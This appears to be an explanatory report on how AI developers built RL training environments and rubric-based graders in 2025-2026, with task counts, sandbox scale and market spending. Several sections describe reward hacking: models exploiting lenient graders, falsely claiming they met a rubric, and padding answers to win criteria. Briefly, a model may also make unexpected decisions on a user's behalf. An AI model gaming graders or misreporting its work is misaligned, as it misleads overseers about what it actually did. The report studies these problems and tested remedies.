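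Aggarwal and colleagues did not rely on final-state checks. Programs that a model wrote to inspect the end result agreed with human verdicts only 43% of the time, mainly because they could not read the files that the applications produced. A vision model that reviewed the whole attempt, using the known answers and a checklist, agreed 93% of the time. The comparison covered only 60 attempts, and hand-written programs might have done better. Still, it shows that a final-state grader is limited by the code that reads the state, which is easier to write for a shop's database than for a medical scan.

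The researchers used the tasks for imitation rather than RL. They trained a model with 2 billion parameters on about 2,000 successful attempts by a stronger one, and the smaller model's success rate rose from 1.6% to 4.4%. When trained on only some of the 200 applications, the model achieved 65% to 87% of the improvement that came from training on all of them when tested on software it had trained on, but only 22% to 27% on other software. If larger models behave similarly, a lab can't cover office work by copying a few popular programs.

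### Office tasks made from files

Much office work involves producing a new document from a folder of existing ones. In *WorkFactory*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 112,686 tasks of this kind for 612 occupations. They took ideas from lists of occupations, real work products and descriptions of professional skills, then found or generated the files each task needed, about four on average.

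The difficulty is making the files consistent with each other. In one example, an employee has to choose a supplier of shipping cartons. The demand forecast determines how many cartons the company will buy, that quantity determines the discount, and the discount affects which supplier is cheapest. If one document gives a discount that doesn't match the quantity in another, the task has no clear answer, even though each file looks fine by itself.

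Zeng and colleagues planned tasks backward from the finished product. For the supplier recommendation, their software listed the calculations, traced each one to the facts it required, and recorded which file should contain each fact. After creating the files, it had a separate model attempt the task without seeing the plan. If that model found that supplier C's freight charge was missing, another model added the figure to the files. A further check made sure the addition didn't include the calculation the employee was supposed to do.

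The researchers compared three versions of the pipeline, each with 5,000 tasks. The table shows the share of tasks in which the test model reported a serious fault. The last row shows how a model trained on each set scored on a benchmark that compares finished professional work and rates models by Elo, the system used in chess.

| | Planning by file | Planning by fact | Planning by fact, with repairs |
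|---|---|---|---|
| Files contradict one another | 32.8% | 25.7% | 4.8% |
| Result does not follow from the files | 24.9% | 6.9% | 3.3% |
| Task cannot be carried out | 10.8% | 6.6% | 0.5% |
| Missing evidence | 9.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Answer leaks or shortcut exists | 1.9% | 3.4% | 0.8% |
| Elo rating after training | 1245 | 1293 | 1326 |

More detailed planning reduced most faults but exposed the answer more often, possibly because the software copied results from the plan into the request. Repairs reduced every fault in the table. On the usual Elo scale, the 81-point difference between the first and last versions means the higher-rated one would win about 61% of direct comparisons. As in *Gym-Anything*, the models were trained by imitation, and Zeng and colleagues leave RL for future work. Faulty tasks could affect RL more, since a model would try each one many times.

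### When the copy teaches the wrong lesson

A grader that checks only the order an agent was asked to change will miss unwanted changes to the customer's other orders. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) looks for this kind of fault in two benchmarks for agents that use applications. The researchers made unwanted changes and tested whether the graders still passed the result. They found tasks where the graders did, but did not measure how training on those tasks would affect an agent.

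Random grading errors are less harmful than consistent ones. Suppose a grader passes 90% of correct attempts and, at random, 20% of incorrect ones. Correct attempts still earn more on average, so RL still favors them. But if the grader always passes attempts that change the right order along with several others, RL does not discourage the extra changes. In one experiment the audit cites, making half of the training graders too lenient lowered the model's true ability by 7 points.

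Graders can also be too strict. The same audit cites a check of 150 runs graded as failures on five computer-use benchmarks, which found that 15.3% of those verdicts were wrong. A stricter rule for the shop might reject any database change except the new address. It would catch the altered orders, but it might also fail an agent because the shop had recorded when the agent last opened a page.

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends attacking a grader before training begins. Its examples of faulty graders include one that accepts the first number in a response and one that treats printed text as proof that a program works. In the paper's experiments, simple searches reliably found answers that exploited such bugs. RL performs a similar search using much more compute.

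It also helps to have a separate model audit the environment itself. In a comparison by Aggarwal and colleagues, the model that built an environment and a separate model both found all the critical faults, but the separate model found an average of 2.1 more problems per environment. In a medical laboratory program, the builder had judged its own patient records realistic. The separate model discovered from the setup script that the builder had made up the records, although comments in the script attributed them to public health agencies.

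These audits mostly test whether a task is correct. A copy of a tool can work perfectly and still differ from the original, with tidier records, fewer interruptions and no slow pages. Li and colleagues report that researchers have studied correctness much more than realism, variety or difficulty. DeepSeek uses real work records to try to make its copies realistic, but its account of the pipeline includes no test of whether the model behaves the same way in a copy as in the real tool.

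## How is professional work scored when there is no single right answer?

A program can look up a delivery address in a database, but it can't tell whether a legal memo gives good advice. Good memos on the same question can differ in almost every sentence, and a single serious error can make a memo bad. For such work, developers have a language model check the answer against a rubric, as OpenAI did with some of deep research's reports.

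### A rubric for a legal memo

An expert, or a model working from an expert's answer, writes a rubric of weighted criteria. A grader model reads the request, the answer being scored and the rubric, and marks each criterion as met or not met. The reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the highest possible total.

In an invented example, a café owner wants to leave a rented shop early. The lease allows this on June 30, 2027, if the landlord receives written notice by December 31, 2026, and the tenant owes no rent. The café owner is a month behind on rent. Two attempts at a memo advising the café owner might score as follows.

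| Criterion | Weight | Memo A | Memo B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Gives June 30, 2027 as the date the tenant can leave | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| 2. States that notice must be in writing and arrive by December 31, 2026 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Warns that the unpaid rent would block the early exit | 4 | Yes | No |
| 4. Recommends a delivery method that provides proof | 2 | No | Yes |
| 5. Cites a court case that does not exist | −4 | No | Yes |
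| Reward | | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The calculation uses the formula from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), under which an answer that avoids a penalized error earns the weight of that penalty. The maximum is therefore 20 points. Memo A earns 18 points, or 0.9 of the maximum, and memo B earns 12, or 0.6. In a GRPO group containing only these two memos, the mean would be 0.75 and the advantages +0.15 and −0.15, so training would favor memo A. An all-or-nothing reward would give both memos zero, and the model would learn nothing from them.

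Oddly, the formula would give a blank page 4 points out of 20, because a blank page cites no imaginary cases. The weights are also open to dispute. A lawyer might think that missing the unpaid rent should count for more than 4 points, because it could make the client lose the whole exit.

### From a medical benchmark to a reward

HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI published in May 2025, showed that experts could write grading criteria in large numbers. Physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for judging a model's replies in 5,000 medical conversations.

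Two months later, researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, used rubrics as the reward itself. One medical question in *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150 at first, to avoid correcting the acidosis too fast. The rubric gives 5 points for applying the formula, 5 for recommending the lower dose and 4 for explaining why. Showing the steps and using the patient's data earn fewer points, and ignoring the danger of overcorrection loses a point.

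To compare rubrics with simpler grading, Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4 |
| RL, grader gives one overall score from 1 to 10 | 23.9 |
| RL, grader also sees a reference answer | 31.7 |
| RL, model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0 |
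| RL, physician-written rubric | 34.8 |
| RL, model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9 |

The best rubric method scored 12 points higher than simple grading. Showing the grader a reference answer, without a rubric, gave a gain of nearly 8 points, so the best rubric method beat that approach by about 4. The paper's headline figure, a relative gain of up to 31%, comes from a separate experiment with about 20,000 medical prompts. Rubrics written by a model with access to reference answers did as well as those written by physicians.

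In all three rubric rows, the grader read the criteria and then chose a single score from 1 to 10. Adding up the weights, as in the lease example, is easier to inspect but did somewhat worse overall. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise," also did worse than a separate rubric for each question.

In a second experiment, the score was 37.2% both with and without the penalties. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models are bad at writing useful penalties because this requires anticipating how an answer will go wrong.

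In the larger experiment, GPT-4o-mini both gave the rewards in training and graded the HealthBench test, so some of the gain could come from learning what GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The trained model also improved on multiple-choice science questions, by up to 7% in relative terms, and that gain is harder to explain this way.

### Rubrics in larger training runs

Moonshot AI had Kimi K2 grade its own creative writing and answers to open-ended questions. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report*, the model wrote several responses to a prompt, then compared them in pairs using a mix of rubrics. Some rubrics described the general values Moonshot wanted in an assistant, some were meant to prevent reward hacking, and human annotators wrote others for particular kinds of request.

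A model that grades itself could drift toward giving high scores to whatever it already writes. Moonshot therefore kept training the grader on attempts at checkable tasks, where the correct verdict was known, hoping this would also improve its grading of essays. The company credits the method with making K2 better at creative writing and at identifying what users want, though K2 was also being trained on many other tasks at the time.

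For V3.2, released in December 2025, DeepSeek gave each general prompt its own rubric and had a model score the responses. It still used rules to score reasoning and agent tasks. DeepSeek had used preference scores only briefly, at the end of R1's training. But it trained V3.2 on general, reasoning and agent tasks together, in one stage of thousands of steps, to keep the model from losing one skill while it learned another. DeepSeek gives few details of the rubrics.

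*QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at Ohio State University and Amazon, gives a much fuller recipe for training agents to search the web and write reports. Each task has a rubric tree, with the overall score at the top, broad requirements as branches, and specific points that a grader can check as leaves. For open-ended reports, the main branches are always instruction following, comprehensiveness, readability and insight, and a model adds criteria under them for the particular question.

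The grader reads the agent's report beside a reference report that another model wrote, and scores both from 0 to 10 on each criterion. The software combines these scores into a weighted total between 0 and 1 for each report, then divides the agent's total by the sum of the two. If the agent's report gets 0.72 and the reference gets 0.78, the result is 0.72 / 1.50 = 0.48. A result of 0.5 or more means the agent at least matched the reference, and earns a rubric score of 1. A result from 0.475 to just under 0.5 earns 0.75, and the score falls in steps to 0 for results below 0.425.

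Citations then affect the reward. Another model opens the cited pages and decides whether they support the claims:

reward = 0.75 × rubric score + 0.25 × share of citations supported × rubric score

A report with a rubric score of 0.75 and 80% of its citations supported earns a reward of 0.5625 + 0.15, or about 0.71. Because the citation term is multiplied by the rubric score, a report that scores zero on the rubric earns nothing for its citations, even if all of them are supported.

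Xie and colleagues adopted this scheme after two simpler ones failed. When the grader judged each report on its own, rating whether it met a criterion fully, partly or not at all, about half of the scores were close to the maximum. When the grader instead compared the agent's report with the reference and recorded a win, tie or loss, the agent lost almost every time. Under both schemes, most attempts at a task received the same score, which left GRPO few differences to learn from.

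The RL stage used only 864 tasks with checkable requirements and 269 open-ended ones. It substantially improved results on report-writing benchmarks but slightly lowered them on Humanity's Last Exam and GAIA. Grading each attempt took about four minutes on average and up to 30 in the worst cases.

### Benchmarks of professional work, and training on it

Several well-known benchmarks test professional work, but each shows only what its developer measures. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, which take an experienced professional seven hours on average. For the main score, professionals in the same occupation compare unlabeled pieces of work, some by people and some by models, and say which is better, without using rubrics. Each comparison took them more than an hour. At that rate, scoring one training step of 8,192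 attempts would take one person about four years of working time.

The AI Productivity Index, or APEX, uses rubrics. It was made by Mercor, a company that hires experts to make training data. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) describes 400 cases in investment banking, consulting, law and medicine, with about 15 criteria each. The paper compares the criteria to unit tests for code, and some are nearly as precise. Open-ended work can contain many parts that have a right answer. In one banking case, the answer must put the investors' annual return at 29.79%, and the grader accepts anything from 29.49% to 30.09%.

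Mercor's later benchmark, *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, January 2026), places agents inside simulated projects with an average of 166 files. Each of its 480 tasks has about four criteria, and an agent must meet all of them to pass. The best of eight models passed 24.0% of the time but met 39.5% of the criteria on average. Vidgen, Mann and colleagues suggest that the share of criteria met is more useful for training because it rewards partial progress. Even short rubrics are easy to get wrong. When other experts did a fifth of the tasks from scratch, they exposed minor problems in 10% of them.

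The most direct claim that closed labs train on such tasks comes from Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, in a talk published as Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*. He said that some frontier labs might buy 50,000 tasks a month, and that rubrics or unit tests could grade them. Foody was selling these tasks to his audience, and he didn't name the labs or say how many tasks were used for training rather than evaluation.

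Foody also described an experiment on GLM 4.7, an open-weight model. RL on 1,800 APEX-Agents tasks, using about $500,000 of compute, raised its corporate law score from 4.7% to 26.6%. This shows that a model can learn from such tasks. It is weaker evidence of general legal skill, because the training and test tasks came from the same company and had the same format. However, Foody reported gains on GDPval too.

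Foody argued that people must write the rubrics for the best models, because a model can't reliably identify its own mistakes. Foody allows for an exception that covers the physician comparison in *Rubrics as Rewards*, which otherwise seems to contradict this argument. In that comparison, a stronger model with access to reference answers wrote rubrics for a much weaker one. A lab training the strongest model available has no stronger model to write its rubrics.

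### How well graders agree with experts

OpenAI trained an automatic grader for GDPval that agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. The grader for APEX-Agents matched experts on 98.5% of 747 pass-or-fail marks. It passed 1.3% of the criteria that the experts had failed, and failed 1.9% of those they had passed.

The gap probably has more to do with the question than with the grader, because choosing the better of two slide decks involves taste, whereas the APEX-Agents criteria are short factual statements. Errors also accumulate when every criterion counts. If each mark has a 1.5% chance of being wrong and errors are independent, about 6% of attempts with four criteria would have at least one wrong mark.

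Cheaper graders are less accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several with a panel of three frontier models. The panel agreed with medical and science experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. GPT-4o-mini matched the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open-weight model from OpenAI, reached 92.1% on both.

These figures are for answers from models that hadn't yet trained against the grader. Training with RL shifts a model toward answers the grader overrates.

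### Learning to please the grader

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a grader's score as a sum of three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Random noise in the scores mostly averages out, and a bias that raises every score equally disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. A bias toward something only some attempts do, such as writing at length or assuring the reader that the answer is correct, causes more trouble. Training makes that behavior more common, and the bias becomes a larger part of the score.

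Mahmoud and colleagues measured this by training a 7-billion-parameter model with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the model had newly satisfied, according to its grader, and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't grow. On HealthBench, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini, the weaker grader, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving.

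The wrong marks fell into three groups of similar size. In the lease example, a grader might accept a memo that mentions written notice but leaves out the deadline, though criterion 2 requires both. It might infer a warning about the unpaid rent that the memo never gives. Or it might accept a general paragraph about tenants' obligations in place of the specific point. The mix of mistakes was similar for both graders, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many.

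Some models learn simply to claim that they have done well. *OPD Before RL* (2026) picked out responses that claimed to be correct or to satisfy the rubric. These averaged 0.83, but 0.42 when a grader marked them again with instructions not to reward such claims alone. In one run, after 600 steps of RL, all eight attempts received full marks on 41% of prompts, so the rubric could no longer be used to rank them. Moonshot had anticipated such false claims with Kimi K2 and added a separate check for responses that said they had followed an instruction when they had not.

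### When the grader is right and the rubric is wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the medical model trained with the stronger grader to the model it started from. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without them. On a 7-point scale, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

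The rubrics' content probably explains this. About 90% of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9% went to criteria that require the grader to check whether a claim is true or that rule something out. HealthBench's physician-written rubrics are less lopsided, at 76% and 23%. A memo on the café lease could earn full marks even if its advice were buried under ten pages of irrelevant property law, because no criterion forbids irrelevant material.

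This evidence is limited because the judges without rubrics were also language models, each training setup ran only once, and the trained models were small by late-2026 standards. The link between the rubrics' content and the worse answers is also only a correlation. But the result fits the earlier finding that model-written penalties made no difference to HealthBench scores.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

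The most obvious remedy is a stronger grader, which roughly halved the decline in overall quality in these experiments but costs more. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini for the rewards and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for occasional checks, because they put Claude's price at 20 times that of GPT-4o-mini.

The checks showed the same pattern as the earlier study. On medical questions, Claude's score for an 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, Claude's score fell about 22 points from its peak. By then the model's answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit.

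To counter this, Yang and colleagues leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, using the same selection for all attempts at a prompt so their scores remain comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then raises the score only some of the time. The method makes individual steps less reliable. If a step left out criteria 3 and 5 of the lease rubric, the ranking would reverse, with memo B scoring 1.00 and memo A only 0.83. These reversals should average out over many steps, and they are less likely to affect an answer that is good in many ways.

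The table gives Claude's average scores for the 8-billion-parameter model late in training, between steps 400 and 600.

| Criteria left out at each step | Medical (%) | Science (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 57.4 |

The gain is small in medicine and larger in science, but the method only slows the decline. With half the criteria left out, the science score still fell 16 points from its peak. Leaving out similarly worded criteria as a group worked better, because otherwise a near-duplicate could keep rewarding the same trick. Giving extra weight to the criteria that best separated good attempts from bad ones did worse than changing nothing.

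Since the peak scores were similar with and without dropout, a developer could also stop training at the peak. The peak is hard to notice because the training grader's score keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no second grader. They show the model the rubric, let it write answers, and measure how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is hidden. This drop shrinks as the model learns what the rubric asks for. In all four of their main runs, the drop was smallest within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked.

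*RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubrics before RL begins. This could complement changes made during training, and it addresses the problem more directly when a rubric omits something important.

Developers can also mix in tasks with checkable answers, as Moonshot, DeepSeek and the QUEST team did. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work in which a mixture of checkable problems and rubric-graded questions produced better results than either alone. But the checkable problems may simply have taught the model more, so this isn't proof that the mixture prevents reward hacking. More directly, developers can check parts of an open-ended answer, as QUEST does with citations. For the café's memo, software could look up every cited case in a legal database, so the penalty for inventing one would no longer depend on what the grader model knows.

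## When did the shift happen, and how far had it gone by late 2026?

The shift from math and code to agentic work was gradual. OpenAI had trained a computer-using agent with RL by January 2025, and its general-purpose models had learned to use tools by that spring. By September, DeepSeek was training one model on reasoning and agent tasks together. In 2026 developers trained on more kinds of tasks, allowed longer attempts and used far more sandboxes.

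### Four ways to date the change

| Marker | Earliest clear case | Date | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A frontier lab releases an agent and says it used RL | OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | January 23, 2025 | Specialized product |
| A general-purpose model learns tool use through RL | OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini | April 16, 2025 | Tasks and proportions undisclosed |
| A report describes RL on reasoning and agent tasks together | Kimi K2, or more clearly DeepSeek-V3.2 | July or December 2025 | Reports can trail the practice by months |
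| A lab considers buying environments on a large scale | Anthropic's reported $1 billion discussion | September 2025 | A discussion, not a purchase |

The first date falls within days of DeepSeek-R1's release, so the math-and-code period and the agentic period overlap.

The third marker depends on how much detail counts as a description. *Kimi K2* mentions a joint RL stage in which the model interacts with real and synthetic environments, but most of the RL tasks it describes are math, logic, programming and instruction following. *DeepSeek-V3.2* states explicitly that one stage combined reasoning, agent tasks and training on human preferences. DeepSeek had already used this pipeline for V3.2-Exp, an experimental model it was testing in September, so the practice predates the December report by at least two months.

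Environment purchases are the weakest guide to timing, because the contracts are private and labs also build environments themselves. The best date for when the change reached a frontier lab's main models is probably April 2025, when OpenAI released o3. For OpenAI, that is the latest possible date, because it had trained the model some time before.

### Why release dates come late

Before releasing an agent, a lab has to build the tasks and the software that runs them, train the model, and test the result. Few labs publish a schedule, but two open projects give some idea of how long this takes.

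*INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from Prime Intellect, which develops open tools for RL. The model's imitation and RL stages, including trial runs, took two months on 512 graphics processors. One RL step took about 25 minutes, so 1,000 steps would take about 17 days.

*K2-Horizon* (2026) covers six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. After pre-training and mid-training, the largest took another 13.3 days to train, including 4.7 days of RL. These figures exclude time spent preparing data, running small experiments and waiting for machines. The team also wrote a new version of its RL software while an earlier stage of training was still running.

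OpenAI almost certainly started training the Computer-Using Agent well before January 2025. If training took about two months, it began in November 2024, but that figure is only an illustration, since OpenAI has not published its schedule and had no established method to follow.

Labs can publish training details months after releasing a model. DeepSeek published R1's RL prompt counts about eight months after the model. A history based on documents will therefore tend to date each step too late, and the error is larger for labs that publish less.

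### Two task lists from 2025

DeepSeek-V3.2 and INTELLECT-3 are general-purpose models trained on both reasoning and agent tasks. The table compares their published RL task counts.

| Kind of task | DeepSeek-V3.2 | INTELLECT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Math | Not given | 21,200 |
| Science | Not given | 29,300 |
| Logic puzzles and games | Not given | 11,600 |
| Single-turn programming | Not given | 8,600 |
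| Search | 50,275 | 2,200 |
| Code repositories | 24,667 | Not given |
| Problems solved with a code interpreter | 5,908 | None listed |
| General tool use | 4,417 | None listed |

Neither list counts the whole mix. DeepSeek counts only its agent tasks, so the share of the mix made up by those 85,267 tasks can't be calculated. Prime Intellect counts everything except repository tasks, and 97% of the 72,900 tasks it counts are math, science, logic or single-turn programming, much like R1's reasoning data.

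Including the missing repository tasks could change these shares. Prime Intellect stored more than 20,000 ready-made copies of software projects for its agents to work on. If each copy served as one RL task, repository and search tasks together would make up about 24% of the total. Senghaas and colleagues do not specify how many of the copies they used.

Task counts are also a poor measure of how a lab spent its compute. An agent working on a repository in INTELLECT-3's training could take up to 200 turns, while a contest problem took one. The token counts from Zhang's survey, 23,000 for an exam problem and 131,000 for a software repair, show how much this can matter. Suppose a lab trains on 10,000 math problems and 2,000 repairs, with 16 attempts at each:

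| | Tasks | Share of tasks | Tokens generated or read | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math problems | 10,000 | 83% | 3.7 billion | 47% |
| Software repairs | 2,000 | 17% | 4.2 billion | 53% |

The repairs make up a sixth of the tasks but more than half of the tokens. A lab can also sample some tasks more often than others. Prime Intellect adjusted its mix of tasks during training to balance performance across subjects, but did not publish the proportions.

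DeepSeek does give one overall figure for compute. It used more than 10% as much on the later stages of training as on pre-training. DeepSeek calls this the post-training budget in one place and the RL budget in another, so it is unclear whether the figure includes imitation learning. The figure combines reasoning and agent tasks, and DeepSeek does not break it down.

DeepSeek did some of that RL before the mixed stage, training separate specialist models for mathematics, programming, logic, coding agents, search agents and other agent tasks. It then trained a single model to imitate examples generated by the specialists. That model performed slightly worse than the specialists, and the mixed RL stage closed the gap.

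Three of the six areas were agentic, but DeepSeek also kept working on math. Alongside V3.2 it trained a variant called Speciale, using RL only on reasoning data, with a weaker penalty for long answers and extra training on proofs. Speciale scored 35 out of 42 on the problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

### Specialist models in 2026

Several developers in 2026 trained a specialist model for each kind of work and combined the specialists afterward, without the mixed RL stage that DeepSeek had used for V3.2, so training everything in one stage did not become universal.

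*KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (March 2026) describes a coding model from Kuaishou. The company trained separate models for repository work, web development, command-line work, web search and general requests. Each went through its own imitation and RL stages before Kuaishou combined them.

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes RL in three domains (general, agentic and coding) at several levels of reasoning effort. According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, an analysis of Moonshot's technical report, the company trained nine complete models, one for each domain at each of three effort levels. Each problem came with a token budget, and an attempt that exceeded it received a reward of −1. Moonshot started with the largest budget and reduced it to produce the models that reason less.

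A tenth model, the student, then learned from all nine. It generated its own attempts, and the specialist for each attempt's domain and effort level scored every token. A token earned a higher reward if the specialist assigned it a higher probability than the student did. This method, called on-policy distillation, gives feedback on each token, whereas ordinary RL may give one score for an attempt of a million tokens.

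In its launch announcement for K3, Moonshot does not give task counts or compute shares for the three domains (Kimi, 2026). It does warn that the model may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf, which it attributes to training that stressed long, difficult tasks.

K2-Horizon, from November, has the most detailed public description of the five specialists behind its largest model.

| Specialist | Tasks per step | Attempts per task | How the grader scores an attempt |
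|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 64 | 32 | A model compares the answer with a reference |
| Tool use | 16 | 128 | Programs check the final database, and a model judges other requirements |
| Knowledge work | 64 | 32 | A model inspects the finished files |
| Reasoning | 64 | 16 | Rules or a model check the answer |
| Instruction following and abstention | 128 | 8 | Programs check constraints, or a model applies criteria |

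Three of the five specialists are agents. The knowledge-work specialist, for example, trained on 5,600 tasks in which it wrote code and ran commands to produce a document or spreadsheet. The reasoning specialist trained on 7,500 problems, mainly in math, science and coding, after the team removed those the model already solved in at least seven of eight attempts.

The last specialist trained on 15,000 prompts, and half of them taught it when to admit ignorance, which is neither math nor agentic work. On a factual question with a known answer, a correct response scores 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" 0.25. On these questions, guessing has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when the guess has more than a 25% chance of being right. On questions that the model should decline, "I don't know" scores 1 and any attempt at an answer scores 0.

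Task counts can also mislead because the number of attempts per task varied. In the table, the model attempted a tool-use task 128 times each time it came up, compared with 8 times for an instruction-following prompt.

Coding is missing from the list of specialists, although the team collected about 133,000 public coding tasks intended for RL, some of them probably duplicates. It used these tasks to generate successful attempts for the largest model to imitate. Because a developer can have many RL tasks without using them for RL, it is harder to interpret what the closed labs buy.

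The team trained separate specialists because it expected mixed training to be harder to control. In a mixed run, skills learned in one domain can immediately help in another, but a domain that improves quickly can crowd out the rest, and bad habits can spread. Separate runs let different groups use different settings and machines. Combining the specialists' weights took a few minutes and kept most of their gains. The team presents separate training as a choice for its first agentic models and plans to work on mixed training later.

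### From thousands of sandboxes to millions

The number of sandboxes shows the growth of agent training more directly than the number of tasks, because each attempt by an agent usually needs its own sandbox. But developers count sandboxes in different ways.

| Date | Model | Reported number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | INTELLECT-3 | More than 4,000 | Running at once, for single-turn programming |
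| Early 2026 | MiMo-V2-Flash | More than 10,000 | Groups of containers running at once |
| March 2026 | KAT-Coder-V2 | Tens of thousands | Running at once |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 51.2 million | Created in total, for training and evaluation |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Millions | Existing at once, across all agent training |
| November 2026 | K2-Horizon | About 4,000 | Total in one RL setup |

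Between INTELLECT-3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the number of sandboxes in use at once rose at least several hundredfold. The comparison exaggerates the growth at any one company, because Prime Intellect, which made INTELLECT-3, is much smaller than DeepSeek. K2-Horizon shows that a university team could still train agents with a few thousand sandboxes in late 2026.

Moonshot's figure of 51.2 million is the easiest to misread because it counts all the sandboxes the company created and discarded over the whole project. They came from about 1.5 million different starting images, or roughly 34 sandboxes per image, which fits a method that runs many attempts at each task. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* gives the same total, but it draws on the same document and so doesn't independently confirm it.

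Most sandboxes do very little at any given moment. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that a sandbox can spend about 98% of its time waiting for the model's next action. Moonshot therefore pauses idle sandboxes so that they use no processor time or memory, and it can restart one in about a twentieth of a second. DeepSeek instead runs many on each machine. It reports a density of 2,500 containers per machine, at which a million would fit on 400 machines.

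*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* attributes the demand to the range of scaffolds, repositories, software and services in its training. DeepSeek also reports using no new algorithms in post-training, and credits essentially all of the gains from that stage to data and environments that were larger, more varied and easier to check. This is the developer's own explanation, and comparing the finished model with V4-Flash can't isolate the effect of the environments, because V4.1-Flash also has a new architecture and a better base model.

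### What labs were buying

The closed labs' suppliers also provide evidence of the change. Barber and Denain's January 2026 article is the best public account of the market at that time. It draws on phone or video interviews with nine people and written answers from another nine, who came from frontier labs, smaller AI developers and companies that sell environments. Most are unnamed. The sample is not representative, and the sellers had a commercial interest in predicting growth.

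One interviewee thought math "might be shrinking" as a subject for new tasks. A lab that buys fewer math problems may still be training on the ones it has. Coding remained in high demand, but buyers wanted tasks closer to an engineer's whole job, including the code editor, GitHub and project-tracking software. The fastest growth was in office workflows, such as filing an expense report or updating a customer's record. One founder of an environment company expected these to "explode this year."

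Several interviewees said a task usually cost $200 to $2,000. A complex software engineering task could cost $20,000, but this was rare. Environments were often a separate expense. A copy of a simple website cost about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a product like Slack. Exclusive rights multiplied the price by four or five.

Contracts typically ran from hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars a quarter. At the usual prices, a $500,000 contract would buy between 250 and 2,500 tasks, far fewer than DeepSeek's 85,267 agent tasks, most of which the company generated or extracted automatically.

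The most widely repeated spending figure is much larger. Barber and Denain report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. Inside Telecom's *RL Environments Ambition the Rise of Agentic AI Companies in the Race* gave the same figure on September 17, 2025. Both articles rely on the same source, the technology news site The Information, and neither establishes that Anthropic approved the budget or spent the money.

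At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. A lab buying the 50,000 tasks a month that Brendan Foody of Mercor mentioned would spend between $120 million and $1.2 billion a year, so the reported sum is possible for a very large buyer paying near the top of that price range. But it would take 50 contracts worth $5 million a quarter each to reach $1 billion in a year, so the plan may have included much larger deals or Anthropic's own work on environments.

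Even $1 billion would be small compared with spending on compute. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on R&D compute in 2026. Training on 5 million tasks would cost $12 billion at Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 in compute per task.

Later reports show that investors expected the market to keep growing, but they don't show what labs spent. Palazzolo reported in *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data* that Fleet, which sells environments, had reached a valuation of $750 million. No confirmed total for any frontier lab's 2026 spending on environments appears to be public.

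### What remains unknown about the closed labs

None of the closed labs has published a list of tasks comparable to DeepSeek's. The companies that sell them environments can't provide this information either, because they often don't know how the labs use them. A lab may use an environment for RL, to test a finished model, or to generate examples for a model to imitate. One employee of an environment company estimated that requests for RL outnumbered requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one. A founder said that labs behind the frontier relied more on imitation because large RL runs are hard to set up.

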